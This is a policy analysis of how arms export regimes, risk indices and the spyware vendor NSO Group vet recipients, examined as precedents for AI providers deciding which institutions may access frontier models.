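Officials assess both the country and the end user. If police or security forces will receive the equipment, officials must establish exactly which branch. The guide warns that there is no strict rule about which branches take part in repression, since the army does so in many states but has no such record in others. The same criteria apply to listed dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses) when there are serious grounds for believing that the armed forces or internal security forces will be the end user.

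Officials may grant a licence only with "reliable prior knowledge of end use". This generally means a thoroughly checked end-user certificate, and governments can also require the recipient to accept verification after delivery. Officials still have a lot of discretion. The guide describes its advice as best practice, not instructions, and member states are "fully entitled to apply their own interpretations", so two governments can read the same file and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rules.

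### The Arms Trade Treaty: is the risk overriding?

The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013, and it entered into force in December 2014. Every EU member state is a party (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/442*, 2025). The treaty covers major conventional weapons and small arms, along with their ammunition and parts.

Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty bans some transfers outright. A state may not authorise a transfer that would breach a UN arms embargo or its other treaty obligations. It also may not authorise one if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. No benefit to the exporter or to regional security can outweigh these bans. But the knowledge required for the last ban is a demanding standard, and a government that suspects the arms would be used for such crimes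 can still say that it did not know.

Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty applies to exports that Article 6 doesn't forbid. The exporting state must assess, objectively and without discrimination, whether the arms "could be used to" commit or facilitate a serious violation of the law of war or of human rights law, among other harms. It must take account of information from the importing state and consider the risk of serious gender-based violence. It then considers what might reduce the risk, such as a training programme agreed between the two states. It has to refuse the export only if an "overriding" risk remains.

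The treaty doesn't define "overriding". The word implies that the risk is weighed against something, presumably the transfer's contribution to peace and security, which the treaty also requires states to assess. Two governments could agree on how likely a police force is to shoot protesters and still decide differently because one sees more value in arming it. Under the EU's Criterion 2, an official who finds a clear risk must refuse the transfer without weighing its benefits. The EU guide nevertheless treats its own rules as consistent with Article 7 and directs officials to use the Criterion 2 considerations when they apply the treaty's human rights test. Article 7 has no comparable list of institutions to examine, so a state outside the EU must decide for itself how to judge a recipient's governance.

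### Validated end users: can this company be trusted in advance?

The closest precedent for vetting a firm or laboratory is the American validated end user programme for trade in sensitive technology. Since 2007, the government has been able to approve a foreign company under this programme, and suppliers can then send that company specified goods without applying for an export licence each time.

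The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, issues the US export rules. *Part 748*, which covers applications, explains how a company qualifies. The applicant describes its owners, its business, any links to governments or armed forces, the items it wants, what it will do with them and how it will keep records. Someone with authority to bind the company signs a statement accepting the restrictions and agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials.

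A committee from the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce then considers the company's record of appropriate use, its compliance with US export controls, its ability to guard against misuse and diversion, and its relationships with other companies. It also considers the export controls of the country where the company operates. The committee must vote within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must be unanimous to admit a company, but a majority can remove one.

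These voting rules put the burden of proof on the applicant. One doubtful department can block a company without showing that it did anything wrong, whereas officials applying the Leahy laws need some information against a unit before they refuse it. A new company starts at a disadvantage because it has no record, though a new police unit would pass Leahy vetting easily.

Approval is also narrow. The general programme covers only sites in China and India, and approved companies in China may use the goods only for civil purposes. The programme excludes items that the United States controls for missile-technology or crime-control reasons. A company must promptly report any material change to the information it gave the government. Approval applies to listed items at listed sites, and the committee must vote unanimously again to add an item. In Anthropic's cyber programme, by contrast, approved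 teams receive new models as they come out.

Validated end-user status gives companies little protection, as the US government showed in August 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the entries for Samsung, SK hynix and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) from the list, effective 31 December. SK hynix also owned the Dalian plant, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole,' Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025). The revocation notice mentions no violation by any of the companies and says only that the committee had decided to remove them. It estimates that suppliers would have to file 1,000 more licence applications a year.

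The public explanation concerned trade policy. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), the department said it was closing a "Biden-era loophole" and putting the companies on a par with their competitors. The programme dates from 2007, however. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost its status at the same time, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, and Washington began approving shipments year by year. All five companies still on the list in May 2026 were affiliates of American firms, such as Boeing and Applied Materials.

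Annual approval has become a negotiation. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Commerce Department was holding up licences for SK hynix's equipment at Dalian. The department had said it would not license equipment that expands or upgrades chip plants in China. SK hynix argued that filling a cleanroom it had built in 2023 was not expansion, and that the extra production would help pay for about $45 billion of new plants in New York. Nobody in the report accuses the company of misuse or diversion. A recipient can meet every condition on its conduct and still lose access because the supplier's government has changed its policy.

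The American rules also contain a version of the programme for data centres that want advanced AI chips, and its conditions are closer to what an AI provider might ask for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* requires an operator to have either a track record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. The operator must have no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence users. It must vet staff, log use, report its stock of chips twice a year and have an accredited outside assessor attest to its security every year. It must also ensure that nobody uses the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance, which means vetting its customers. The human rights condition is the weakest, since an operator can meet it with only a plan.

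### Where American practice departs from the text

Those data-centre guidelines were still in the regulations in August 2026, but the Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the wider rule they came from and would not enforce it in the meantime. A company that read only the regulations would therefore misunderstand what the US government currently requires.

The Leahy laws have an older gap that matters more for arms. The State Department's statute covers assistance under the Arms Export Control Act, and in 2014 the Congressional Research Service listed government-to-government arms sales among the things the statute covered. By January 2025 the service was reporting that the laws "are not applied" to those sales or to commercial ones, because the executive branch takes "assistance" to mean only what American public money pays for. Under these laws, a police force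 is therefore vetted if it receives donated rifles, but not if its government buys the same rifles.

Officials may also apply the rules unevenly between countries. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports in which former State Department officials said that aid to Israel goes through a different process from aid to other countries. The department has also generally vetted recipients of some counter-narcotics and anti-terrorism aid, even though the law exempts that aid.

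The United States isn't bound by the Arms Trade Treaty's test. It signed the treaty in 2013 but never ratified it, and in 2019 it told the UN that it did not intend to become a party.

### One police request under four sets of rules

Suppose the interior ministry of Norvania, an invented country, wants 300 carbines and 300 riot shields for its border police. Nobody has reported abuses by the border police. Three years ago a UN body found that the riot police in the capital had tortured detainees, and Norvania has prosecuted no one. Both forces draw their weapons from the same armoury, and the country holds an election in four months.

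If the United States is donating the equipment, Leahy vetting should clear the border police, since officials have no credible information against that unit. Officials would refuse the riot police. If the ministry asked for the equipment without saying which force would get it, the State Department would list the riot police as ineligible, and Norvania would promise in writing not to give them any of it. Leahy vetting does not apply if Norvania is paying for the equipment.

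An EU licensing official would probably refuse the carbines. The border police have a clean record, but the official must also consider the unpunished torture, the shared armoury and the coming election. Together these are good grounds for finding a clear risk that the riot police would get the carbines. A more lenient government might accept a separate armoury and grant the licence.

In a proposed sale of carbines and shields, the Arms Trade Treaty would cover only the carbines. Article 6 wouldn't prohibit the sale, because there is no embargo and the exporter doesn't know of any planned atrocity. Under Article 7, the exporter would have to acknowledge that the carbines could be used for serious violations. It could then ask for a separate armoury and a register of serial numbers, decide that the remaining risk wasn't overriding, and approve the sale, though another exporter could refuse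 on the same facts.

The Validated End-User committee would never consider the torture, because Norvania isn't an eligible country and riot shields are crime-control items, which the programme excludes. The ministry's supplier would have to apply for an ordinary licence instead. If the programme were open to police forces, the border police would have to document their own record and let American officials inspect the armoury.

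| Rules | Whom officials assess | What leads to refusal | If nobody has reported anything | Answer for the border police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy laws | The unit | Credible information of one gross violation | The unit passes | Yes if the equipment is aid; no vetting if it is a sale |
| EU Common Position | The country and the end user | A clear risk that the item might be misused | Officials still need reliable knowledge of the end use | Probably no |
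| Arms Trade Treaty | Mainly the likely use of the arms | Known atrocities, or an overriding risk after mitigation | The exporter must still assess the risk | Either, for the carbines |
| Validated End-User programme | The company and its sites | Any one department's doubt | The applicant must still make its case | Not eligible |

In a variant of this example, a border police officer tortured a smuggler last year, a local newspaper reported it, and a court sent the officer to prison. Under the Leahy laws, that one case is enough to bar the whole unit until the Secretary of State reports to Congress that Norvania is bringing those responsible to justice. The conviction should make that report easy to make, and an EU official would count the conviction in Norvania's favour. If Norvania had no free press and no working courts, the torture might never have come to light, and the border police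 would then have passed Leahy vetting without delay.

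## Which facts about a recipient predict misuse?

An official who refuses carbines to Norvania because the state left torture unpunished assumes that certain facts about a recipient predict its later behaviour. An AI company that counts outside oversight in a customer's favour makes the same kind of assumption. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions, but mostly on whole countries and rarely on individual ministries, police units or firms.

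A study of courts and torture can test for association, prediction or prevention. Association means that countries with weak courts have more torture on record. Prediction means that knowing how independent the courts are improves guesses about countries or years that the researchers set aside when they fitted their statistical model. Prevention means that strengthening the courts reduces torture. A provider choosing among applicants needs prediction and can ignore causes. If it offers access on condition that the applicant appoints an inspector, it is counting on the inspector to prevent misuse. Most of the evidence shows only association, and with thousands of observations a factor can be statistically significant while barely improving anyone's guesses.

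### Courts and repression

*An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression* (Hill and Jones, 2014) tests which of the usual explanations for repression improve predictions of it. Hill and Jones used scores for political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings outside the law, which political scientists derive from the annual human rights reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department.

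Hill and Jones used two methods. The first, cross-validation, fits a statistical model to part of the data and checks its predictions on the rest. They started with a model that used only a country's population and income per head, then compared it with models that each added one proposed cause, such as elections or treaties. If the predictions did not improve, the proposed cause added nothing useful.

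The second method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts countries by a series of yes-or-no questions. Hill and Jones shuffled the values of one factor at a time, so that Norway might get Chad's score for judicial independence, and measured how much less accurate the forest became.

Few factors helped much to predict abuse. Democracy and civil war were strong predictors, but Hill and Jones explain in *Predicting Government Violence to Improve Theory and Practice* (2014) that they aren't very useful because they overlap with the abuse they are supposed to predict. A government that jails and kills large numbers of opponents soon stops counting as a democracy, and scholars call a conflict a civil war only after a certain number of deaths, many of them probably civilian.

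Legal institutions predicted abuse better than most other factors. Judicial independence, constitutional guarantees of a fair trial and a common-law legal system were all good predictors, as were government revenue from natural resources and a large young population. Features of domestic politics generally improved predictions more than international ones. After publishing the article, Hill and Jones reran the analysis with factors they had left out, and a different measure of judicial independence was among the best predictors.

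This is the best evidence that an assessor should ask about courts before asking about elections. But the judicial scores may have some of the same overlap as the democracy scores, since an expert who knows that a country tortures prisoners is unlikely to call its judges independent. Hill and Jones also say that their analysis "cannot properly be called forecasting". Cross-validation can let a statistical model use a country's data from 1989 and 1991 to predict its record in 1990, which is much easier than predicting next year's.

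Researchers can also get cross-validation wrong. *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong* re-examines a different study, in which Muchlinski and colleagues reported that random forests predicted the outbreak of civil war better than older methods. Other scholars were already citing the study, but it had used a single round of cross-validation both to tune its model and to measure the model's error. When the critics separated the two steps, the study's main conclusion no longer held.

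### Past violence and first offences

A recipient's own record is the other obvious thing to check, and the evidence for this comes mostly from forecasting. The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, estimates each country's risk of a new mass killing, which it defines as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group within a year. Its *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* lists a history of mass killing among the strongest predictors. It also lists a large population, high infant mortality and ethnic division, which a provider would struggle to justify holding against an applicant.

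Past violence also helps predict future violence within countries. Blattman, Dube and colleagues tried to predict local violence in Colombia and Indonesia a year ahead, using unusually rich data. Detailed histories of violence were the best predictors. Their models reliably identified places where violence persists but were poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalation. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, also note that the start of a crisis is much harder to predict than its continuation.

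Wars tend to last, so a forecaster who repeated the previous year's list of the ten deadliest countries would probably get several right. This makes some forecasting results less impressive than they look. PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute, reports that its forecasting system correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023.

A fairer test compares a forecast with the assumption that nothing will change. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) does this for the HydraNet system, using 36 months of data that its developers had held back. One measure is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen case with violence above one without. For violence involving a state, the no-change assumption scored 0.70 and HydraNet scored 0.94. However, HydraNet was slightly worse at predicting how much violence there would be, with an average squared error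 of 0.024 against 0.020. A vetting officer would mostly want to know where violence will occur, and HydraNet is much better at predicting that than the amount.

None of these systems assesses a police unit or a ministry. *Predicting police and military violence* comes closer, because it proposes using machine learning to predict abuses by the armed forces in individual municipalities of Colombia and Mexico. But a municipality may have several forces in it, and a unit can move from one municipality to another.

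The forecasting record partly supports the Leahy laws. Past abuse is one of the best available predictors of further abuse, so officials have good reason to screen for it. But a clean record is much less useful for predicting whether a recipient will commit a first offence. Providers of a new kind of tool have to worry about first offences, because no applicant has had the chance to misuse that tool before.

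### A good predictor may be a bad condition

A fact that helps predict misuse doesn't necessarily make a good condition of access. The Early Warning Project has found that countries that haven't ratified an optional protocol to the main UN treaty on civil and political rights are at greater risk of mass killing. Its *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) warns that persuading a government to ratify the protocol wouldn't necessarily prevent any killing. Governments that ratify may be those already less inclined to kill. If a provider demanded ratification in return for access, applicants would ratify, and ratification would no longer help the provider predict misuse.

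Hill and Jones are less careful about the difference between predicting abuse and causing it. In their second analysis, economic sanctions predicted abuse better than many domestic factors did, and they saw "a straightforward policy implication", since governments can change sanctions more easily than they can change another country's courts. But governments often impose sanctions because a country is abusive, so sanctions could predict abuse very well without causing or preventing any of it.

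The same problem affects the internal controls that AI companies ask for. Suppose laboratories with an anonymous reporting channel had fewer incidents. The channel might have prevented incidents, or careful laboratories might be more likely to set up a channel. In the second case, a careless laboratory that sets one up to qualify for access will be just as careless afterwards.

### Corruption and diversion

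Corruption is usually thought to predict diversion, because a storekeeper who can be bribed will sell rifles from the armoury. The Cato Institute's *2021 Arms Sales Risk Index* describes how thousands of small arms in Papua New Guinea, including American M-16 rifles, reached illegal militias.

Much of what outsiders know about diversion comes from arms tracing. Investigators read a diverted weapon's markings and follow the paperwork back to its last lawful owner. This can show how a particular weapon was diverted, but not how often diversion happens, because nobody traces the weapons still in the armoury. To learn whether corruption predicts diversion, researchers would need to compare corrupt and honest recipients, including those that lost no weapons.

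Transparency International's Government Defence Integrity Index scores the risk of corruption in a country's defence institutions, which is closer to the recipient than a score for the whole public sector. But an exporter would still have to compare the scores with later losses to find out what they predict.

The best-known attempt to combine such indices for arms sales comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The Cato Institute's *2022 Arms Sales Risk Index* gives each country a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 100, by averaging published indices of four things:

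| Risk | Data |
|---|---|
| Corruption | Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index |
| Instability | The Fragile States Index |
| Treatment of its own people | Freedom House's Freedom in the World index, and the expression and information score from the Human Freedom Index |
| Conflict | The Global Terrorism Index and the Uppsala–PRIO data on armed conflict |

The average country scored 45 in 2021. Among American customers, Taiwan scored 14, Britain 30, Saudi Arabia 73 and Turkey 74.

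Averaging a recipient's risk scores can hide the one that matters most. If the four risks count equally, a state that scored 90 for its treatment of its people and 10 on each of the other three would average 30, the same as Britain. Cato's researchers seem aware of this, since they recommend treating an extreme score on any single risk as a red flag. Scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with how a recipient is run. Kuwait's conflict score fell from 100 to 1 when the country stopped supporting the Saudi war in Yemen. Many countries' scores dropped sharply when the Global Terrorism Index changed its data source, and Cato had to adjust for the change.

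Cato doesn't present its index as a forecast of what recipients will do with their weapons. In the appendix, its researchers write that they "assume" corrupt and fragile states are more likely to lose or misuse weapons, and that they don't claim to predict specific outcomes precisely. Cato acknowledges in the 2021 edition that more work is needed to document the connection between small-arms sales and diversion or abuse. It supports the connection with case studies of Mexico, Ethiopia and the Philippines, but these were chosen to illustrate the connection, so they can't test it. Cato says that American small arms have directly contributed to the violence in Mexico, yet Mexico scored 49 when the average was 40, which would not have stood out to a licensing officer who looked only at the score.

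A proper test would compare the scores from 2018 with a list of the customers that diverted or misused American weapons over the next five years, to see whether high scorers did so more often. Compiling the list would be the hard part. The Stimson Center's *The Hidden Costs* (2024) criticizes a "dangerous lack of public transparency" in American security assistance, which it says shields the trade from analysis as well as from oversight.

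Comparisons of risk scores are hard to interpret without data on outcomes. George Mason University's *Analyzing Risk Assessment for Foreign Arms Sales* (2018) reported that, when the index first appeared, 32 of the 167 countries receiving American weapons and training scored worse than the average of 16 countries that were banned from receiving them. Either Washington was ignoring risk, or the index was measuring something other than what had led to the bans. *Power, Profit, or Prudence?* (Thrall, Cohen and Dorminey, 2020) later found no evidence that risk assessment affected American sales, but this finding about the seller doesn't show how well the index predicts what buyers do.

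### Who bought spyware

Spyware is a closer parallel to a frontier model than a rifle is. Feldstein and Kot (2023) inventoried its government buyers in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. They found that at least 74 governments had bought spyware or digital forensics tools from commercial firms between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. The world has roughly 90 of each by the usual count, so about half of the autocracies bought these tools, compared with about a third of the democracies.

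The inventory counts purchases, so these are not rates of misuse. Feldstein and Kot said of its earlier version that not all uses led to abuses. The inventory also includes digital forensics devices, which extract data from phones the police have seized, so a government can be on the list because its detectives unlock suspects' phones with a warrant. More than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies have bought such tools for criminal cases.

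Democracies also misuse spyware, even though the market is weighted toward autocracies. A rule that approved every democracy would have approved Greece, where government operators used the spyware Predator against a journalist and an opposition leader. The vendor Paragon later had similar trouble with Italy. Feldstein and Kot conclude that authoritarian and democratic states alike routinely conduct unlawful surveillance.

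Counting documented abuses instead of purchases has the same weakness as Leahy vetting, since abuses come to light only where people look for them. NSO Group, FinFisher and Hacking Team appear most often in the inventory. They were market leaders, but journalists also concentrated on them, and a data breach at Hacking Team in 2015 exposed its emails and invoices. A leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers led reporters to more than 1,000 people selected by NSO's customers. NSO gave countries its own risk score before selling to them. A state that bought from an obscure firm with better security may have done just as much harm and have no documented abuses.

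Relying on publicly known cases can badly mislead an assessor, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 30 of 100 agencies in closed countries misuse spyware and investigators uncover 10% of those cases, while 10 of 100 agencies in open countries misuse it and investigators uncover 60%. The public record would contain three abusers from the closed countries and six from the open ones. An assessor who relied on it would conclude that agencies in open countries were twice as likely to misuse spyware, when they were actually a third as likely.

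Forecasters face the same gap. The Early Warning Project's list of the 30 riskiest countries missed 12 of the 33 mass killings that began after 1993. In three of those cases, one in Somalia and two in Syria, the data were too incomplete to produce a forecast. An assessor should therefore treat missing information about a recipient as a reason for concern, or at least to look harder, and never as evidence of a clean record.

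### What is known about institutions themselves

Most of what a provider can ask an applicant about lies below the level of the country, and the evidence there is much thinner.

Independent authorisation has the most support. If a judge has to approve each use of a surveillance tool, someone without a stake in the operation can refuse. Hill and Jones's results on judicial independence fit this idea, but they concern a country's courts in general and abuses such as torture. A country can have excellent courts and still exempt its intelligence service from their oversight. This research has not tested whether prior approval by a judge reduces the misuse of spyware, or of anything like a frontier model.

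Outside audit has less support as a predictor, because none of the forecasting work described here compares audited agencies with unaudited ones. An auditor may deter misuse or only discover it, and the agencies that volunteer for an audit may be those that expect to pass. The American guidelines for data centres reasonably require an outside assessor every year, but they rest on judgement.

Punishment of past abuse is harder to assess as a predictor because it only happens where there has been abuse. Past violence predicts future violence, and impunity is probably part of the reason. To find out whether punishment lowers the risk, researchers would have to compare forces with similar records of abuse, some of which had punished their offenders and some of which hadn't. The US government could try this with the units it has readmitted to aid under the Leahy laws.

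The evidence that a narrow mandate predicts less misuse consists mainly of examples. Feldstein and Kot argue that states cite national security and public order to justify letting agencies use spyware on almost anyone. An agency whose legal purpose is repairing flaws in hospital software has fewer such excuses. It also has less to gain from misuse, so if agencies with narrow mandates do behave better, the mandate may be only part of the reason.

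Much of the research on police does not fill these gaps. *Challenges in Creating Humane and Equitable Policing* quotes a 2021 review by the US National Academies, which said that studies had mostly looked at whether policing reduced crime rather than at how policing harmed the public.

There is no evidence on any of the four for AI customers. In their public accounts of trusted-access programmes, the companies don't say how many approved institutions went on to misuse a model, or how those institutions differed from the rest. When a provider asks about background checks, audits or courts, it is relying on research on torture and war, or on common sense. Both may well be right, but nobody yet knows how much weight to give the answers.

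### What a warning is worth

Even a good test gives many wrong results when misuse is rare. Suppose 1,000 institutions apply for access, 50 of them would misuse it, and the provider has a test that catches 80% of the misusers but also flags 20% of the others. The test would catch 40 misusers and wrongly flag 190 other institutions. These figures are invented, and the test is probably better than anything a provider has now.

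| | Would misuse access | Would use it properly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Cleared | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged applicants, or 17%, are misusers. If the provider refuses everyone the test flags, it stops those 40 but wrongly refuses 190 others, and it still clears 10 misusers. The test does help, since 1.3% of cleared applicants are misusers, compared with 5% of all applicants.

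Before the test, the odds that an applicant is a misuser are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The test flags 80% of misusers and 20% of proper users, so a flag multiplies those odds by four, giving 4 to 19. For a cleared applicant, the original odds are divided by four, giving 1 to 76.

The probability that a flagged applicant is a misuser therefore depends on how common misusers are among those who apply. If 1% of applicants were misusers, as might be true of water companies, fewer than 4% of flagged applicants would be misusers. If 20% were misusers, as might be true of interior ministries inclined toward surveillance, half of the flagged applicants would be misusers, and so would about 6% of those cleared. The same test result should therefore lead to different decisions in the two groups. No provider has published the share of its applicants who would misuse access, and providers probably can't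 know it yet.

The Early Warning Project shows the effect with real data. In its 2020 analysis, the project treats a country as high risk if its estimated chance of a new mass killing is at least 4%. This threshold catches 71% of mass killings and flags about 30 of some 160 countries each year, so its accuracy is close to that of the invented test. Yet it produces about 20 false alarms for every new mass killing, because only about 1% of countries see one begin in any year. India came fourth of 168 countries in the project's December 2025 ranking, with a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing by the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. That figure is alarming for a country of India's size, but it also implies a 92.5% chance that no new mass killing would begin.

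Whether a 17% risk justifies refusal depends on the stakes. In the invented example, the flagged applicants include 190 proper users for every 40 misusers. Refusing them all makes sense if one case of misuse does more than 4.75 times as much harm as one proper use does good. Misuse of a model that can write working attacks on a power grid very likely exceeds that threshold, while misuse of a tool that helps analysts summarise reports might not. If one case of misuse did more than 76 times as much harm as one proper use does good, the provider should refuse even the applicants that passed.

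A provider can also investigate flagged applicants further instead of refusing them outright. If it gave the 230 flagged applicants a second test, as accurate as the first, and refused only those that failed both, it would refuse 70 applicants, of whom 32, or 46%, would be misusers. False refusals would fall from 190 to 38, while false clearances would rise from 10 to 18. This works only if the second test uses new information, such as interviews with the agency's inspector or a review of its past warrants. If both tests rely on the same country indices and press reports, an applicant that fails the first will nearly always fail the second.

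## What happened when surveillance vendors scored their own customers?

Spyware companies began judging government customers years before AI providers did. The Israeli company NSO Group licenses Pegasus, a program for secretly reading the messages and files on somebody's phone. It sells Pegasus only to state agencies and needs an Israeli export licence for each sale. Since April 2020 it has also had a written procedure for human rights due diligence, a company's process for finding, preventing and answering for harm linked to its products. NSO scored countries, interviewed agencies, turned some away, and published figures on how often it did so.

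NSO's position was closer to an AI provider's than an arms manufacturer's, because NSO was a private seller of a powerful digital tool and judged foreign police forces and intelligence services for itself. The main difference is that Pegasus exists to break into phones, whereas most institutions that apply for a frontier model want it for ordinary work, so misusers were probably more common among NSO's applicants than they are among Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

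### From published indices to a risk rating

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) describes how the company vets possible customers. When a sales team finds one, it asks the company's compliance lawyers for permission to pursue the deal. The lawyers first give the customer's country a score between 1 and 100 by combining nine published indices, including Freedom House's ratings, the Economist Democracy Index and Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. A high score is good, unlike in the Cato Institute's arms sales index, which uses several of the same sources.

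The lawyers then put the deal into a category from A to D, with D the riskiest. They consider the product, the territory where the customer could use it, the type of agency and its mission, the length of the licence, export rules, and the country's status under human rights treaties. The country score and the category together give an initial risk rating. These are the ratings for the first three categories in NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021):

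| Country score | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | Low | Low | Moderate |
| 45–60 | Low | Moderate | Elevated |
| 25–45 | Moderate | Moderate | Elevated |

In 2021 NSO raised the minimum score for doing business from 20 to 25. It also keeps a list of 58 countries, a little under a third of the world's total, to which it will not sell.

The lawyers look at the agency more closely in the next stage. They can study the country's surveillance law, the agency's internal procedures and local press coverage, interview the customer, and commission reports from private investigators. But the initial rating determines which of these steps they must take, so an agency in a well-regarded country gets a lighter check, and the lawyers are likely to miss a bad one there.

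Every customer also signs assurances that it will use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime, get written approval from an independent authority, and investigate complaints. Customers rated moderate or elevated may have to accept more, such as training, on-site audits or a cap on the number of phones they can infect. NSO concedes that there are "obvious and serious limits" to what a company can demand of a sovereign government.

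### Who could refuse a sale

NSO gave the final decision on the riskiest sales to a committee of its board. In 2021 the committee had five members:

- Shalev Hulio, the chief executive;
- Shmuel Sunray, the general counsel;
- Asher Levy, the executive chairman;
- Stefan Kowski, a founding partner of Novalpina Capital, the private equity firm that had invested in NSO;
- Gunter Schmid, a senior adviser at Novalpina, who chaired it and whom NSO also called an independent adviser.

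All five committee members worked for NSO or its investor, and they could decide by simple majority. By the end of 2023 the committee consisted of a new chief executive, Yaron Shohat, the same general counsel, NSO's co-founder Omri Lavie, another director, and one independent director, Yuval Karniel. Two years earlier, NSO had listed Karniel among its outside advisers on human rights.

Less risky sales needed approval only from a management committee that included the chief executive, the general counsel and the head of the client business. The general counsel could also change the compliance lawyers' risk rating before either committee saw the file.

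These committees did refuse some business. The two reports give comparable, though not identical, figures:

| | 2021 report | 2023 report |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60, in 40 countries | 56, in 31 countries |
| New opportunities refused on human rights grounds | About 15%, May 2020 to April 2021 | About 10%, since 2021 |
| Value of refused business | Over $300 million to date | Over $80 million a year |
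| Customers cut off after misuse investigations | 5 since 2016 | 6 in two years |

According to the 2023 report, refused deals made up about 35% of the total value of applications. If that figure and the 10% cover the same applications, the average refused deal was worth nearly five times as much as the average deal that went ahead. NSO seems to have given up substantial revenue, so it is hard to dismiss the whole procedure as a show. The refusal rates leave out countries on the banned list, since NSO's staff weren't supposed to bring those deals to the management committee.

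However, the vetting appears to have wrongly cleared about one customer in ten, counting only the cases that came to light. NSO had about 60 customers and cut off six of them in two years, after investigations pointed to possible "systematic product misuse". NSO may have accepted some of the six before it had a vetting procedure, so the rate for customers that went through the full assessment could be lower.

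NSO preferred a different figure, reporting in 2021 that allegations of misuse concerned less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus over three years. Both figures can be right, because one counts customers and the other counts uses. An agency that infects the phones of 999 drug traffickers and one opposition campaign manager has a misuse rate of 0.1%, but it may still have interfered in an election. The 0.5% also covers only alleged misuse, and people who never discover that an agency hacked their phone can't report it.

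NSO's 2023 report claimed that the company's compliance work had significantly reduced reports of misuse, but its published numbers don't show a fall. NSO counted 12 reports in 2020 and 39 from 2021 through 2023, an average of 13 a year. Perhaps most of the 39 came in 2021, when journalists published the leaked list of phone numbers, and reports fell afterwards, but NSO gave no annual breakdown. Amnesty International's *NSO Group’s new transparency report is “another missed opportunity”* (2021) had already said that the first report read "more like a sales brochure".

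### What NSO could see

In 2021 NSO stated that it had "no visibility" into how customers used Pegasus. The 2023 report repeated that NSO didn't operate Pegasus and knew nothing about the people its customers investigated, and said NSO couldn't see use in real time. But Pegasus logs what each operator does, including which phones they target, and the customer can't alter or delete the log. NSO can read it during an investigation, with the customer's permission. A customer that refuses to cooperate can lose access, and NSO has a "kill switch" that remotely shuts down the whole system.

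NSO therefore had strong powers to act on misuse but relied on outsiders to report it. In 2020, eleven of its twelve investigations and preliminary reviews followed reports from outside whistleblowers, journalists or campaign groups. Like Leahy vetting, this process had a blind spot in countries where such people can't work.

Polish officials now dispute NSO's long-standing claim that it has no access to the data its customers collect. In October 2026, prosecutors in Poland said that data from Pegasus had left the country through servers NSO controlled, which gave the company the technical ability to read it, but they acknowledged having no evidence that it had done so. On 2 December the prime minister, Donald Tusk, went further and said NSO had "full access", according to Smalley (2026), in *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware*.

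Amnesty International takes a position between the two. Its adviser Elina Castillo Jiménez said that NSO's internal documents show the company running the delivery and relay infrastructure and monitoring customers' systems (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). If so, NSO could probably have noticed some misuse without waiting for a journalist to report it. WhatsApp went further in its lawsuit against NSO, arguing in 2024 that NSO operated the spyware itself.

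Both sides of the sale had an interest in keeping the seller ignorant. An agency has good reasons to keep a foreign company away from its investigations, and the company can't be blamed for what it had no way to see. Microsoft was in a similar position because it chose not to open its Israeli customer's content, out of respect for the customer's privacy.

### Testing the score on Spain, Poland, Hungary and Mexico

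Researchers have documented Pegasus attacks on politicians, journalists or activists in all four of these countries. NSO started using its procedure only in 2020, after the first of these attacks, so the useful test is whether the procedure would have led NSO to refuse the sales.

Nobody outside NSO can calculate its country scores exactly, because it has never published the weights, but three of its sources can stand in for the rest. The table gives their 2016 values, from the year before Polish agencies began using Pegasus. The Economist's ten-point scale has been multiplied by ten, and the last column is a simple average of the three. The table also includes Saudi Arabia for comparison.

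| Country | Freedom House | Corruption Perceptions Index | Economist Democracy Index | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 94 | 58 | 83 | 78 |
| Poland | 89 | 62 | 68 | 73 |
| Hungary | 76 | 48 | 67 | 64 |
| Mexico | 65 | 30 | 65 | 53 |
| Saudi Arabia | 10 | 46 | 19 | 25 |

In Mexico the documented attacks began earlier, in 2015, but the country's corruption and democracy scores had been slightly better in 2014.

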